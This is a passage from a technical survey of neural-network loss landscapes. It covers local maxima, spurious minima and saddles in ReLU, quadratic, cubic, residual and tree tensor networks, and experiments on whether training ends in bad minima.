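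Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, used the same non-negative sum to cover flat maxima as well. Where the sum of the second derivatives is non-negative, the loss at a point is at most its average over any small sphere around that point. At a local maximum, no value on a small enough sphere exceeds the value at the centre, so every value on it must equal the centre value. This is the maximum principle, and it implies that a ReLU network's loss is constant around any local maximum near which it is smooth. The result can fail where the loss is not smooth. In the two-weight network, the point w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 is a local maximum, but the loss falls on one side of it and stays level on the other.

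Milne pointed out that the proof also covers deep linear networks, whose loss is a polynomial in the weights and therefore smooth. A polynomial that is constant in a small region is constant everywhere, so a deep linear network has no local maxima unless its loss never changes. Kawaguchi's earlier proof used two cases. If the product of all the weight matrices after the first is not zero, some change to the first matrix raises the loss. If the product is zero at a critical point with no upward curvature, an arbitrarily small change to the weights makes it non-zero without changing the loss, so the first case applies.

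### Squashed outputs and fixed output weights

These guarantees can fail if the output passes through an activation. In the one-weight sigmoid example, the squared error is a continuous function of one variable with two strict minima, so it must have a local maximum between them. At that maximum, the training point with input 10 contributes about −0.19 to the second derivative, and the other point contributes about 0.001. Squared error is convex in the sigmoid's output but not in its weighted input, so it does not meet Botev and colleagues' condition.

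With more weights, the lowest route between two minima normally crosses a saddle, but the loss can also have local maxima. In Auer and colleagues' construction with several inputs, combining one local maximum for each weight gives a local maximum of the whole loss, just as combining minima gives a minimum. Ten examples with two inputs give at least 4² = 16 local maxima, and a hundred examples with ten inputs give at least 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

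The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier with output biases has no local maxima, whatever activations its hidden layers use, because its second derivative in each output bias is always positive. For a sigmoid output ŷ, this derivative is the sum of ŷ(1 − ŷ) over the examples. The same formula holds for each class when a classifier with several outputs uses the softmax function to turn its scores into probabilities.

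Fixing the output weights can also create a peak. In the teacher-student networks that Safran and Shamir studied, there are no biases and every output weight stays at 1. Suppose the teacher has two perpendicular neurons, the student has one, and the student's weights are all zero. The loss is then 0.659. If the student's weight vector has length r, the loss is

0.659 + ¼r² − r(g₁ + g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the values of (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π for its angles with the two teacher neurons. Each value is positive unless the student neuron points exactly opposite that teacher neuron, and it cannot point opposite both. The smallest possible sum is 0.048, at 135 degrees from each. Moving a distance of 0.1 from the origin therefore lowers the loss in every direction, to between 0.586 and 0.657. The origin is a strict local maximum, shaped like the tip of a cone.

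A student with more neurons also has a local maximum at the origin, and no others. At any other point, some neuron has non-zero weights, and the loss curves upwards as that neuron's weight vector gets longer, so the point is not a maximum. Without the activation, the student would be a linear model with a convex loss and no local maximum. The activation therefore adds a local maximum, but gradient descent moves away from it when started anywhere nearby.

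### Two complete classifications

Two papers classify every critical point for a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, with biases throughout. The loss is the squared error integrated over an interval of inputs, and the target is a sloping straight line. A linear model fits this target exactly, so any spurious minimum comes from an activation the task does not require. In both papers, the output bias rules out local maxima.

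*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2021) covers ReLU, leaky ReLU and the quadratic activation z². For a ReLU network trained on the target x on the interval from 0 to 1, every hidden neuron at a spurious minimum is either dead on the whole interval or active only at one endpoint, with an output weight whose sign would increase the error if the neuron became active further inside. The network predicts the constant ½, and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. These minima exist at every width and form a single connected set.

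The remaining critical points with positive loss are saddles. Some also predict the constant ½. At the others, the prediction zigzags around the target, with an even number n of equally spaced corners and a loss of 1/(12(n + 1)⁴). With two neurons, one such saddle is

½ + ⅔ max(0, x − ⅓) − ⅔ max(0, ⅔ − x).

The network's output has slope ⅔, then 4/3, then ⅔ again, and its loss is 1/972, or about 0.001. Training can therefore slow down when the network already fits the target closely.

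Cheridito and colleagues found only saddles and global minima for leaky ReLU and quadratic activations. The leaky ReLU result is compatible with Yun and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to targets that no linear model fits.

The quadratic result does not extend to the cubic activation z³, which Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, classified in July 2026. Three cubic neurons can produce the target exactly, since

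(x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³ = 6x.

With one or two neurons, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, and the weights must grow without limit as the loss approaches zero. An exact fit with the activation zᵈ requires at least d neurons.

For the target x on the interval from 0 to 1, the network at every cubic spurious minimum computes

½ + 5.6(x − ½)³,

with a loss of 1/75, or about 0.013. A single neuron can do better. The network (10/3)(1 + 0.1x)³ − 10/3 equals x plus small terms in x² and x³, and its loss is 0.002.

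| Activation | Local maxima | Spurious minima | Loss there, for the target x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | every neuron dead, or active only at an endpoint | 1/12 |
| Leaky ReLU | none | none | |
| Quadratic | none | none | |
| Cubic | none | every neuron active | 1/75 |

The cubic minima therefore do not involve dead neurons. At each minimum, every neuron's weighted input is zero when x = ½, and the neurons differ only in how much of the coefficient 5.6 each contributes. For a spurious minimum, exactly one contribution must be positive and the rest negative. Contributions of 6.6 and −1 give a spurious minimum, but 2.8 and 2.8 give a saddle with the same predictions.

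The difference arises when the two zero points move apart. With equal contributions, shifting them to 0.4 and 0.6 adds 0.168(x − ½) to the prediction, which makes it more nearly linear and lowers the loss from 0.0133 to 0.0112. With contributions of 6.6 and −1, moving the points apart so that the quadratic terms cancel adds a negative multiple of x − ½, which raises the loss. Ding and colleagues proved that splitting a neuron leads to the same pattern of one positive share and the rest negative when the matrix M is negative in every direction. In the cubic network M is zero in one direction, so their theorem does not cover it, and Ibragimov and colleagues proved that case directly. Since extra neurons can always take small negative contributions, the cubic network has these spurious minima at every width.

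## Nonlinear models that keep the linear property, 2017 to 2026

The loss of a deep linear network is convex in the product of its weight matrices. If the product is not optimal, some small change to the weights lowers the loss. Some nonlinear models have the same structure, with another matrix in place of the product. Others have no spurious minima, but this depends on how the data are generated or on the loss function.

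### Quadratic activations

Take a network with one hidden layer, activation z² and no biases. With input weights w₁, …, wₖ and output weights v₁, …, vₖ, it predicts

v₁(w₁·x)² + … + vₖ(wₖ·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + vₖwₖwₖᵀ.

With d inputs, M is a symmetric d × d matrix. The prediction is linear in the entries of M, so the squared error is convex in M but not in the weights.

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, fixed the output weights and trained only the input weights. They required at least d positive and d negative output weights, so the network has at least 2d hidden neurons and can produce every symmetric M. They proved that the squared error then has no spurious local minima for any data set, and that every critical point other than a global minimum has a direction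 of negative curvature.

Their proof uses the matrix S = Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where rᵢ is the error on example i. Its entries are the slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of M, so M is a global minimum if S = 0. At a local minimum of the weights, the slope with respect to each wⱼ is zero. This slope is a multiple of vⱼSwⱼ, so Swⱼ = 0 for every neuron with a non-zero output weight. If the weight vectors of either the positive or the negative neurons span the whole input space, S must be zero.

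Otherwise, the positive neurons' weight vectors are linearly dependent, since there are at least d of them and they do not span. So there are numbers cⱼ, not all zero, for which the sum of vⱼcⱼwⱼ over these neurons is zero. Adding tcⱼb to each wⱼ, where t is small and b is any vector, changes M by a positive multiple of t²bbᵀ, because the first-order changes cancel. The loss changes by a positive multiple of t²bᵀSb, up to smaller terms, so bᵀSb cannot be negative. The same step with the negative neurons subtracts a positive multiple of t²bbᵀ, so bᵀSb cannot be positive either. Therefore bᵀSb = 0 for every b, and S = 0.

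XOR is an example with two inputs. Code the inputs as 1 and −1, and let the target be 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The target is then

−x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)²,

so a quadratic network can compute it with one positive and one negative neuron. With output weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, the theorem applies. When all the input weights are zero, half the sum of the squared errors is 2. Giving one positive neuron the weights (0.1, −0.1) lowers it to 1.922, so the origin is not a local minimum.

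The theorem depends on fixing the output weights. Suppose training can change them and the only example has input 1 and target 1. If all the output weights are −1 and all the input weights are 0, no small change to the weights can raise the prediction above 0, so this point is a spurious local minimum at any width. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that some output weights are positive and stay positive. It is therefore compatible with the counterexamples of Yun and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues, which cover the quadratic activation but let training change the output weights.

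Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, set every output weight to 1, so M has no negative eigenvalues. They proved that d hidden neurons are enough to rule out spurious minima for any data and any convex, twice differentiable loss, even with weight decay. Weight decay adds no spurious minima here because the sum of the squared input weights equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, so the penalty is linear in M and the loss plus the penalty stays convex in M. In the three-weight linear network, by contrast, weight decay turned a saddle into a spurious minimum.

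Du and Lee also covered networks with fewer than d neurons. If the number of neurons k satisfies k(k + 1)/2 > n, where n is the number of examples, adding a tiny random quadratic term to the loss removes all spurious minima with probability one. For 60,000 examples with 784 inputs each, 346 neurons are enough. A dimension count shows that, with the random term, the k weight vectors at any critical point are almost surely linearly dependent, which makes the step along b possible. The guarantee applies to the altered loss, but the original loss at its global minimum is close to the lowest possible, and the gap shrinks with the size of the random term.

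These widths are sufficient but not necessary for training to succeed. In experiments with 20 inputs and 100 examples, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues drew random quadratic teachers and trained students from several random starts. The fitted probability that every run reached a global minimum passed one half between five and six neurons, far below the 40 in their theorem. Spurious minima could still exist at these smaller widths, since a few random starts might miss them.

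### A single neuron with the right kind of data

Auer and colleagues chose inputs and targets for which a single sigmoid neuron has exponentially many local minima. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, instead studied random inputs with labels generated by a neuron of the same kind. The label of an input x is 1 with probability σ(θ₀·x) and 0 otherwise, where θ₀ is an unknown weight vector and σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to minimise the squared difference between the label and σ(θ·x).

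No θ fits such labels exactly, because they are random. But averaging over the labels for a given x leaves

(σ(θ·x) − σ(θ₀·x))² + a term that does not depend on θ.

The first term is the loss on targets that θ₀ fits exactly. Auer and colleagues' argument for data that a single neuron can fit therefore applies, and the population loss has no spurious minima.

A finite sample adds noise, which could create small dips in the loss. Mei and colleagues proved that with on the order of d log d examples, the noise creates no such dips, with high probability. They restricted the weights to a ball and showed that throughout it, the gradient and second derivatives of the empirical loss are close to those of the population loss. Away from θ₀, the population gradient is too large for the noise to cancel, so the empirical loss has no critical point there. Near θ₀, both losses curve upwards in every direction,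 so the empirical loss has exactly one minimum. Gradient descent approaches it exponentially fast.

For ten inputs, d log d is about 23, though the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. With ten inputs, Auer and colleagues' construction still has its many local minima at a hundred examples, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. The minima disappear because random data from a matching model do not contain the inputs of very different sizes and the contradictory targets that the construction needs.

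Mei and colleagues' method applies to other smooth losses. If the population loss has clearly non-zero curvature in every direction at each critical point, then with a large enough sample, the empirical loss has one matching critical point of the same kind for each one in the population loss. The proof compares second derivatives, so the loss must be smooth.

### Leaky ReLU with a hinge loss

The hinge loss for two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, is max(0, 1 − yŷ), where ŷ is the network's output. It is zero when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Laurent and von Brecht studied this loss for networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*.

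For a fixed choice of which neurons are on for each example and which examples have positive loss, the total loss is linear in each weight separately, so its second derivative in each weight is zero. The maximum principle, which Milne used for local maxima, therefore applies to local minima as well, so where the loss is smooth, they occur only where it is locally constant. All other local minima lie at corners, where the loss is not smooth. Laurent and von Brecht proved that local minima at corners that do not border a level region always have positive loss. For fully connected leaky ReLU networks and generic data, they also proved that local minima in or next to level regions have zero loss. So if such a network can reach zero loss, its suboptimal local minima are exactly those at corners that do not border a level region.

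They then showed that sharp minima do not occur on linearly separable classes for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, provided that the two classes have equal total weight in the loss. A short argument covers nearly every case. Because the classes are linearly separable, some function u·x + β is positive on one class and negative on the other. A small multiple of (u, β) can be added to the input weights and bias of every neuron with a positive output weight, and subtracted from those with a negative output weight. Because a leaky ReLU has a positive slope everywhere, this change moves every output towards its correct side and lowers any positive loss.

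If all the output weights are zero, this change has no effect. A similar step works when the classes have equal weight, but if one has more, the network can get stuck at a corner of the hinge loss. One example has positive points at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a negative point at (−1, 0). With a leaky slope of 0.1, a one-neuron network with input weights (0, 1), output weight 0 and output bias 1 is at a spurious minimum with loss 2.

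A ReLU has slope zero when it is off, and the argument breaks down if an example activates no neuron. For classes of equal weight, Laurent and von Brecht proved that spurious minima occur only with such "dead data points". To see how such points trap a network, let the inputs 2 and 1 have label 1 and the input −1 have label −1, and consider the network

4 max(0, x − 1.5).

It outputs 2, 0 and 0, so the summed loss is 2. Small changes to the neuron do not change its outputs on the last two examples, and changing the output bias helps one of them exactly as much as it hurts the other. Yet max(0, x + 1) − 1 has zero loss. With a leaky slope of 0.1, the same weights give a loss of 1.2, and increasing the input weight from 1 to 1.1 lowers it to 1.16.

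The leaky ReLU result depends mostly on the assumption that the classes are separable, which means that a linear model already reaches zero loss. Like Cheridito and colleagues' results for leaky ReLU and quadratic activations, it does not cover the data on which Yun and colleagues found spurious minima. Laurent and von Brecht found that their result does not extend to the usual hinge loss for more than two classes.

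### Residual networks and the best linear model

In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds its input to its own output, so the input has a direct route to the last layer. Shamir compared such networks with linear models in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* (2018). One version predicts

w·x + v·f(x),

where f is any network with weights θ of its own. For fixed θ the prediction is linear in w and v, so a convex loss is convex in them. At a local minimum, no change to w and v alone can lower the loss. One of the available choices is v = 0 with the best linear weights as w, so the loss at a local minimum cannot exceed that of the best linear model. The argument uses nothing about the activations in f.

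Shamir used the same convexity to analyze training on one example at a time. However θ changes, the updates of w and v are ordinary gradient steps on a sequence of convex functions, one per step. A standard bound for such sequences therefore guarantees an average loss not much above that of the best linear model.

Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018), in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*, proved a similar guarantee for a type of ResNet with any depth and any activations. The title uses "bad" in a weak sense, to mean worse than the global minimum of a corresponding classical model, such as a linear one. They also guarantee a further improvement from the features that the residual part computes. For example, with w·x + v·f(x) and squared error, a local minimum is at least as good as the best linear fit that uses the inputs and the features f(x) together, so it beats the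 linear model unless the features can't reduce the linear model's errors.

The simple argument fails for ResNets with several blocks if a single output vector w multiplies the sum of the input and all the blocks' outputs, because changing w alone no longer recovers the linear model. *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) studies this architecture. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, all three papers need assumptions about the architecture and compare local minima only with the best linear predictor, so their results do not guarantee that a local minimum fits a nonlinear target.

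The three-point data (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) show how much room this leaves. Add a skip connection to a network with one ReLU neuron, so that it predicts

ax + c + v max(0, wx + b).

At a = 0, c = 2/3, v = 0, w = 0 and b = 1, the neuron is on at all three points and stays on after any small change. The outputs at those points therefore stay on a line, and the loss can't fall below the best line's 1/3, as in the network without the skip. With a = −1, c = 0, v = 2, w = 1 and b = 0, the network computes |x| and fits the data exactly, so the first setting is a spurious minimum. Its loss is the highest the ResNet bound allows. All the minima in Yun and colleagues' theorem on ordinary ReLU networks also have the same loss as the best linear model.

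The bound rules out worse outcomes. An ordinary ReLU network whose neurons are all dead can be stuck at the best constant, but a network with a skip connection can always improve on that constant when a sloping line fits better. Guaranteeing that a local minimum fits the target exactly requires more assumptions. In Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem, a learned linear skip guarantees this for planar teachers, non-negative output weights and Gaussian inputs, where no neuron is always on.

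### Tree tensor networks

Furman and colleagues looked for a nonlinear model that has no bad local minima but can still represent functions that are hard to learn. Their tree tensor networks have no activations. In a deep linear network, each layer receives one vector from the layer before. In a tree tensor network, a node can receive several vectors, from the input or from other nodes, and its output is linear in each one separately. The simplest case is the product xy, which is linear in x and linear in y but not in the two together. The nodes form a tree, and a tree without branches is a deep linear network.

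These networks can compute logical functions. If the bit 0 is coded as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1), a node with eight weights can compute the XOR of two bits, and a tree of n − 1 such nodes can compute the parity of n bits. Furman and colleagues use a theorem by Kearns to show that gradient descent cannot learn every parity function in a number of steps polynomial in n. The same limit applies to ReLU networks because they can also represent parity.

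Their main theorem concerns the squared error averaged over all inputs, for any target that the tree can represent. It states that every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is a global minimum with zero loss. A setting θ of the weights is minimum-norm if

‖θ‖ ≤ ‖θ′‖ for every θ′ that computes the same function,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. In the two-weight linear network, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same predictions, but only (1, 1) is minimum-norm. For a product of zero, only the origin is.

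If gradient descent with infinitely small steps starts at a minimum-norm point, it stays at such points. In the two-weight network, this is because w₁² − w₂² never changes. Furman and colleagues argue that starting near the origin is therefore enough in practice, although small random weights meet the minimum-norm condition only approximately.

A small example shows how a local minimum can arise without the condition. Let the inputs be (x₁, x₂), (y₁, y₂) and (z₁, z₂, z₃), each with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0, and let the target be x₁y₁z₁ + x₂y₂z₂. One node turns x into two signals p₁ and p₂, another turns y into q₁ and q₂, and a third combines these with z. Suppose that p₁ = x₁, q₁ = y₁, p₂ = q₂ = 0, and the third node computes

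p₁q₁z₁ + p₂q₁z₃ + p₁q₂z₃.

The output is x₁y₁z₁, so the network has learned one of the two terms. To learn the other, it must set p₂ = εx₂ and q₂ = ηy₂ and add δp₂q₂z₂ to the third node. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then

½(1 − εηδ)² + ½ε² + ½η².

At ε = η = δ = 0.1 the loss is 0.509, compared with 0.5 at the start. The other small changes to the weights don't lower the loss either, so the starting point is a spurious minimum. It is not minimum-norm, because the last two terms of the third node contribute nothing and could be removed. Without them, the loss is ½(1 − εηδ)², the three-weight linear loss, and the same step lowers it to 0.499.

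Shrinking the two idle terms in the example to zero leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss can then decrease. Furman and colleagues proved that such a path exists from every parameter setting with positive loss, so the landscape has no spurious valleys even without the minimum-norm condition.

Furman and colleagues' theorem concerns the loss without a penalty, though they summarise it as the absence of spurious minima for regularised solutions. Weight decay drives the weights towards minimum-norm settings, but it can also add spurious minima to the loss. For example, the three-weight linear network is a tree tensor network, and weight decay makes the origin a spurious minimum of its penalised loss.

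Other assumptions are necessary too. If the tree cannot represent the target, spurious minima can appear even when each connection carries a single number. The task is then to approximate a table with three or more indices by a product of vectors, which generally has spurious minima, although the corresponding problem for matrices has none. Networks whose nodes form a ring instead of a tree can also have spurious minima.

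If the landscape is this favourable, something other than local minima must make parity hard. Furman and colleagues point to saddles. They proved that every critical point with positive loss has unused capacity on at least one connection between nodes. In the parity network, one such point has all weights equal to ½. There, the output gives equal scores to "even" and "odd" for every input. Within some distance of this point, a move of length r lowers the loss by at most a constant times

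r^(n/2 + 1).

At a small distance r from a strict saddle, the loss can fall in proportion to r², and near the origin of the three-weight network it can fall in proportion to r³. With 64 input bits, the exponent is 33. This result describes the loss surface around one point and does not show that training runs pass near it. Furman and colleagues conjecture that hard targets produce very flat saddles more generally. The proof assistant Lean has checked their theorems on local minima and on unused capacity.

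### Corners in the loss: robust phase retrieval

Mei and colleagues could carry a favourable population landscape over to a finite sample because their loss was smooth. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, proved that this step can fail if the loss has corners, even with noiseless data and a model that can fit them exactly. Their problem, robust phase retrieval, is to recover a vector w* up to sign from measurements (w*·x)² at Gaussian inputs x. The loss is

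the average of |(w·x)² − (w*·x)²|.

In neural-network terms, this is a single neuron with quadratic activation, trained with absolute error.

The population loss has global minima at w* and −w* and no other local minima. If w* has length 1, the other critical points are the origin and the vectors of length about 0.44 perpendicular to w*. All of them have a direction of negative curvature, so Wang and colleagues call the landscape benign. (The origin is a local maximum, which they count among the strict saddles.)

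The empirical loss, however, can have sharp spurious minima, where the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum. For any fixed number of inputs d ≥ 4, the probability that it has one stays above 0.136 as the number of examples n grows. These minima lie close to the saddles of the population loss and approach them as n grows.

Wang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a function of one variable:

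−t² + ā|t|,

where ā is the average of n independent standard normal numbers. Its expected value is −t², which has a maximum at t = 0. But ā is positive with probability ½, and close to zero the term ā|t| is larger than t², so the function then has a local minimum at t = 0. With 10,000 numbers, ā is typically about 0.01 in size. If ā = 0.01, the dip extends to t = ±0.005, and climbing out of it requires a rise of only 0.000025. More data make the dip smaller, but the chance that it exists remains ½. Smooth noise behaves differently: −t² + āt is still a downward parabola, with its peak slightly shifted.

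In phase retrieval, each example creates a corner in the loss at the weights that fit it exactly. A sharp spurious minimum lies where d such corners meet. There are on the order of nᵈ ways to choose d examples, and each choice gives candidate points. Roughly one candidate in n lies close enough to the population saddles. Such a candidate is a minimum only if its d corners offset the combined slope of all the other examples. That slope varies by about √n in each of d directions, but the corners can offset only a bounded amount, so the chance that they offset it is of order n^(−d/2). Multiplying these factors shows that the expected number of spurious minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1). A few samples with very many minima could produce a large average, so Wang and colleagues also bounded the variation of the count to obtain the probability of 0.136. ChatGPT proposed counting minima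 in the thin region around the saddles.

The corners in this problem come from the absolute value in the loss, since the activation z² is smooth. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a slightly smoothed version of this loss has a benign empirical landscape. A related formulation squares the error and uses |z| as the activation, so its corners come from the activation. In the work they cite, it was still an open question whether that version has spurious minima with a single neuron.

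In simulations with four inputs and between 12 and 64 examples, more than half of the samples had a sharp spurious minimum, so the bound of 0.136 is probably far from tight. Yet these minima seldom stopped training when there were enough data. With 100 inputs, Wang and colleagues started noisy gradient descent close to the population saddles, where their proof places the spurious minima. Runs recovered w* much more often at around four examples per input, and how close to the saddles they started made little difference.

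## Whether training reaches spurious minima, 2016 to 2026

Spurious minima matter to training only if runs end in them, and a proof that they exist doesn't show whether runs do. Descent seldom stopped at the sharp minima that Wang and colleagues studied in phase retrieval. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, however, about 87% of runs missed the global minimum when student and teacher both had 17 neurons. Where a run ends depends on its starting point, which is easier to analyse, and on the path descent takes from there.

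### How often a random start is a good one

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, assumed that each neuron's starting weights are drawn independently from a distribution with no preferred direction, as in most standard schemes. They proved that for deep networks with a convex loss and no bias in the last layer, if the starting loss is higher than that of a network that always outputs zero, then under mild conditions there is a path from the starting weights to a global minimum along which the loss always decreases.

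The proof uses the fact that multiplying the last layer's weights by a number c multiplies every prediction by c. It begins with any route from the start to a global minimum, however high the loss along it. At each point of the route, setting c = 0 makes every prediction zero, which gives a loss below the starting loss, while a large enough c gives a loss above the starting loss. Varying c along the route can therefore make the loss fall steadily to just above its value at c = 0. At the end of the route, c returns to 1 and the loss falls to the global minimum.

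At least roughly half of all random starts meet the condition on the starting loss. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses every prediction and gives an equally likely start. If the loss is strictly convex, at least one of the two starts has a higher loss than a network that always outputs zero.

The theorem does not guarantee a path out of Yun and colleagues' minima, because those minima have the same loss as the best linear model, which is no higher than the zero network's. Even where the theorem does guarantee a path, gradient descent may not follow it.

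For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Safran and Shamir divided the weight space into the same cells that He and colleagues later used, and subdivided those cells by the signs of the output weights. A starting point is good if its cell contains weights that reach the network's lowest possible loss.

Suppose the N training inputs are linearly independent, so there are at least as many input dimensions as examples. Then n neurons give a good start with probability at least

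1 − N(3/4)ⁿ.

For each example, the proof requires a neuron that is on for that example and has an output weight with the same sign as the target. A given neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼. Because the inputs are linearly independent, that neuron can produce the right value on that example and zero on the others without leaving the cell. With 1,000 examples, 40 neurons give a 99% chance that every example has such a neuron. This is an easy case because a linear model can also fit such data exactly.

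The same approach makes a good start more likely on a ReLU version of Auer and colleagues' examples with many minima. A single neuron's chance of a good start shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs d, but n neurons have a chance of at least 1 − 2d(3/4)ⁿ, which is 96% for 100 inputs and 30 neurons. For general data that a small network can fit, however, the guarantee requires a width that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

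*Exponentially Vanishing Sub-Optimal Local Minima in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Soudry and Hoffer, 2017) compares the volumes of good and bad cells when there are many more examples than neurons. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons, one output and no biases, and is trained with squared error. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels can be any assignment of 0s and 1s. As the number of examples N goes to infinity, the number of inputs d must lie between √N and N, and the number of neurons m between N log⁴N/d and N.

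As in Soudry and Carmon's theorem, a minimum inside a cell can be spurious only if fewer than N of the dm conditions on the errors are independent. This requires a very repetitive on/off pattern, which random weights almost never produce. The cells with minima that misclassify more than a fixed fraction of the examples have a total volume of at most about

exp(−γN^(3/4)(dm)^(1/4)),

where γ depends on that fraction. The volume of the cells with perfect solutions is at least about exp(−2N log N). The bad cells become negligible in comparison once dm outgrows N log⁴N, hence the condition on the width.

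Both volumes may be tiny, so a random start may well lie in a cell of neither kind, from which descent has to cross into other cells. Soudry and Hoffer also point out that a very small region can attract many runs. Even in the two-weight ReLU network, five runs in eight end at spurious minima, which fill only half the plane.

The theorem applies in a limit that ordinary data sets do not approach, because log⁴N alone is about 14,000 for 50,000 examples. Soudry and Hoffer therefore trained ReLU networks of practical size, with about one weight per example, to sort images into two groups.

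| Images | Examples | Hidden neurons | Training examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 89 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 16 | 0% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1,280,000 | 105 | 0.1% |

A network can classify every example correctly while its squared error is still above the minimum, so these runs may not have reached global minima. In separate runs on random Gaussian data, the final squared error was below 10⁻⁷. No neuron's weighted input was close to zero at the end of those runs, so they had ended inside cells, not at corners of the loss.

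### Starting real networks in the wrong place

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, deliberately put image classifiers into bad minima. They extended Yun and colleagues' construction to ReLU networks with any depth, any number of outputs and any continuous loss. If no layer is too narrow, then for every local minimum of a linear classifier's loss, the network's loss has a local minimum with the same predictions on the training data.

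To test this, they trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it into a deep fully connected network with biases large enough to keep every neuron on for every image, and continued training. The loss went from 1.5702 to 1.5699, and every neuron stayed on. They also tried starting with large biases but no linear classifier, and repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers and about 11 million weights.

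| Starting point | Fully connected network, final loss | ResNet-18, final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0061 | 0.00014 |
| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.570 | |
| Biases raised by 20 | 2.330 | 2.307 |
| Random biases from −50 to 50 | 2.315 | 2.303 |
| Random biases from −10 to 10 | 0.220 | 2.303 |
| All weights zero | | 2.303 |

A network that gives each of the ten classes probability 1/10 has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303, so most of the altered starts ended with a network that had learned nothing. The exception was the fully connected network with biases between −10 and 10, which ended at a loss of 0.220. To get even that, Goldblum and colleagues had to switch off momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the fully connected network ended at a loss of 2.16 with biases between −5 and 5, compared with 0.026 from the standard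 start.

Standard initialization schemes set the biases at or near zero. A large bias makes a ReLU neuron on for every image or off for every image, which is the condition for the linear and dead minima in the theorems. The evidence that the runs ended at true minima is strongest for the copied classifier, because the theorem guarantees a minimum there. For the other fully connected runs, Goldblum and colleagues estimated the smallest curvature at the end of training and found no negative values. They report no curvatures for ResNet-18, so those runs may have stopped on plateaus or near saddles.

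The copied minimum is also much sharper than the end of the standard run, with a largest curvature of about 114,000 against 24. Plain gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. That limit is about 0.00002 for the copied minimum and 0.08 for the standard one, which may be one reason ordinary runs do not end at such sharp points. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that practitioners avoid bad minima because they have tuned their initialisation schemes and optimisers over many years.

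### Failure from small random weights

Training can also fail without large biases. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer that start from very small random weights. Such starts interest theorists because they tend to lead to simple solutions.

While the weights are tiny, the predictions are close to zero, so the errors are close to minus the targets. Each neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of target times input over the examples that activate it. Neurons turn much faster than they grow, so they line up in a few directions before the network has learned anything. Boursier and Flammarion call this early alignment.

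Their failing data are three points much like the earlier three-point example, for instance (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1). The network has hidden biases but no output bias. If (w, b) stands for a neuron's input weight and bias, a neuron that is on at all three points turns towards

1 × (−0.9, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.9, 1) = (0, 2.1),

which means towards giving the same output everywhere. A neuron that is on only at x = 0.9 turns towards (0.9, 1), which switches it on at the other two points as well, and it joins the rest.

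All these neurons then act as one. They grow until the network predicts 0.7 at every point, which is the best straight line, and half the sum of the squared errors is 0.27. Yet two neurons are enough for a perfect fit:

max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, 2.5x − 1.25).

Neurons with negative output weights can't help. The errors at the three points are −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, so the middle prediction needs to come down. If a neuron has outputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ there, giving it a small output weight of −ε changes the loss by about

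0.3ε(z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂).

This is never negative, because the ReLU is convex and the middle input lies halfway between the other two.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that, for a positive-volume set of three-point datasets, networks of every width fail to reach a global minimum in training. The starting weights must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width, and each neuron's output weight must start at least as large as the length of its input weight vector. If every output weight is strictly larger, training ends at a spurious local minimum. If the two are equal, some neurons can shrink to zero, and training then ends at a saddle.

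The result is consistent with earlier theorems by Chizat and Bach and by Wojtowytsch, which guarantee global minima for infinitely wide networks but assume a smooth activation or an infinite data set. Training does fit these three points if the input weights start larger than the output weights, because some output weights then change sign during alignment. A wide leaky ReLU network also fits them, unless the starting weights shrink as the width grows. Boursier and Flammarion expect both setups to fail on more complicated data, and one of their simulations with larger input weights did. Large starting weights avoid the problem in very wide networks, but the weights then hardly move during training, and predictions on new data can be worse.

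### Leaving saddles one group at a time

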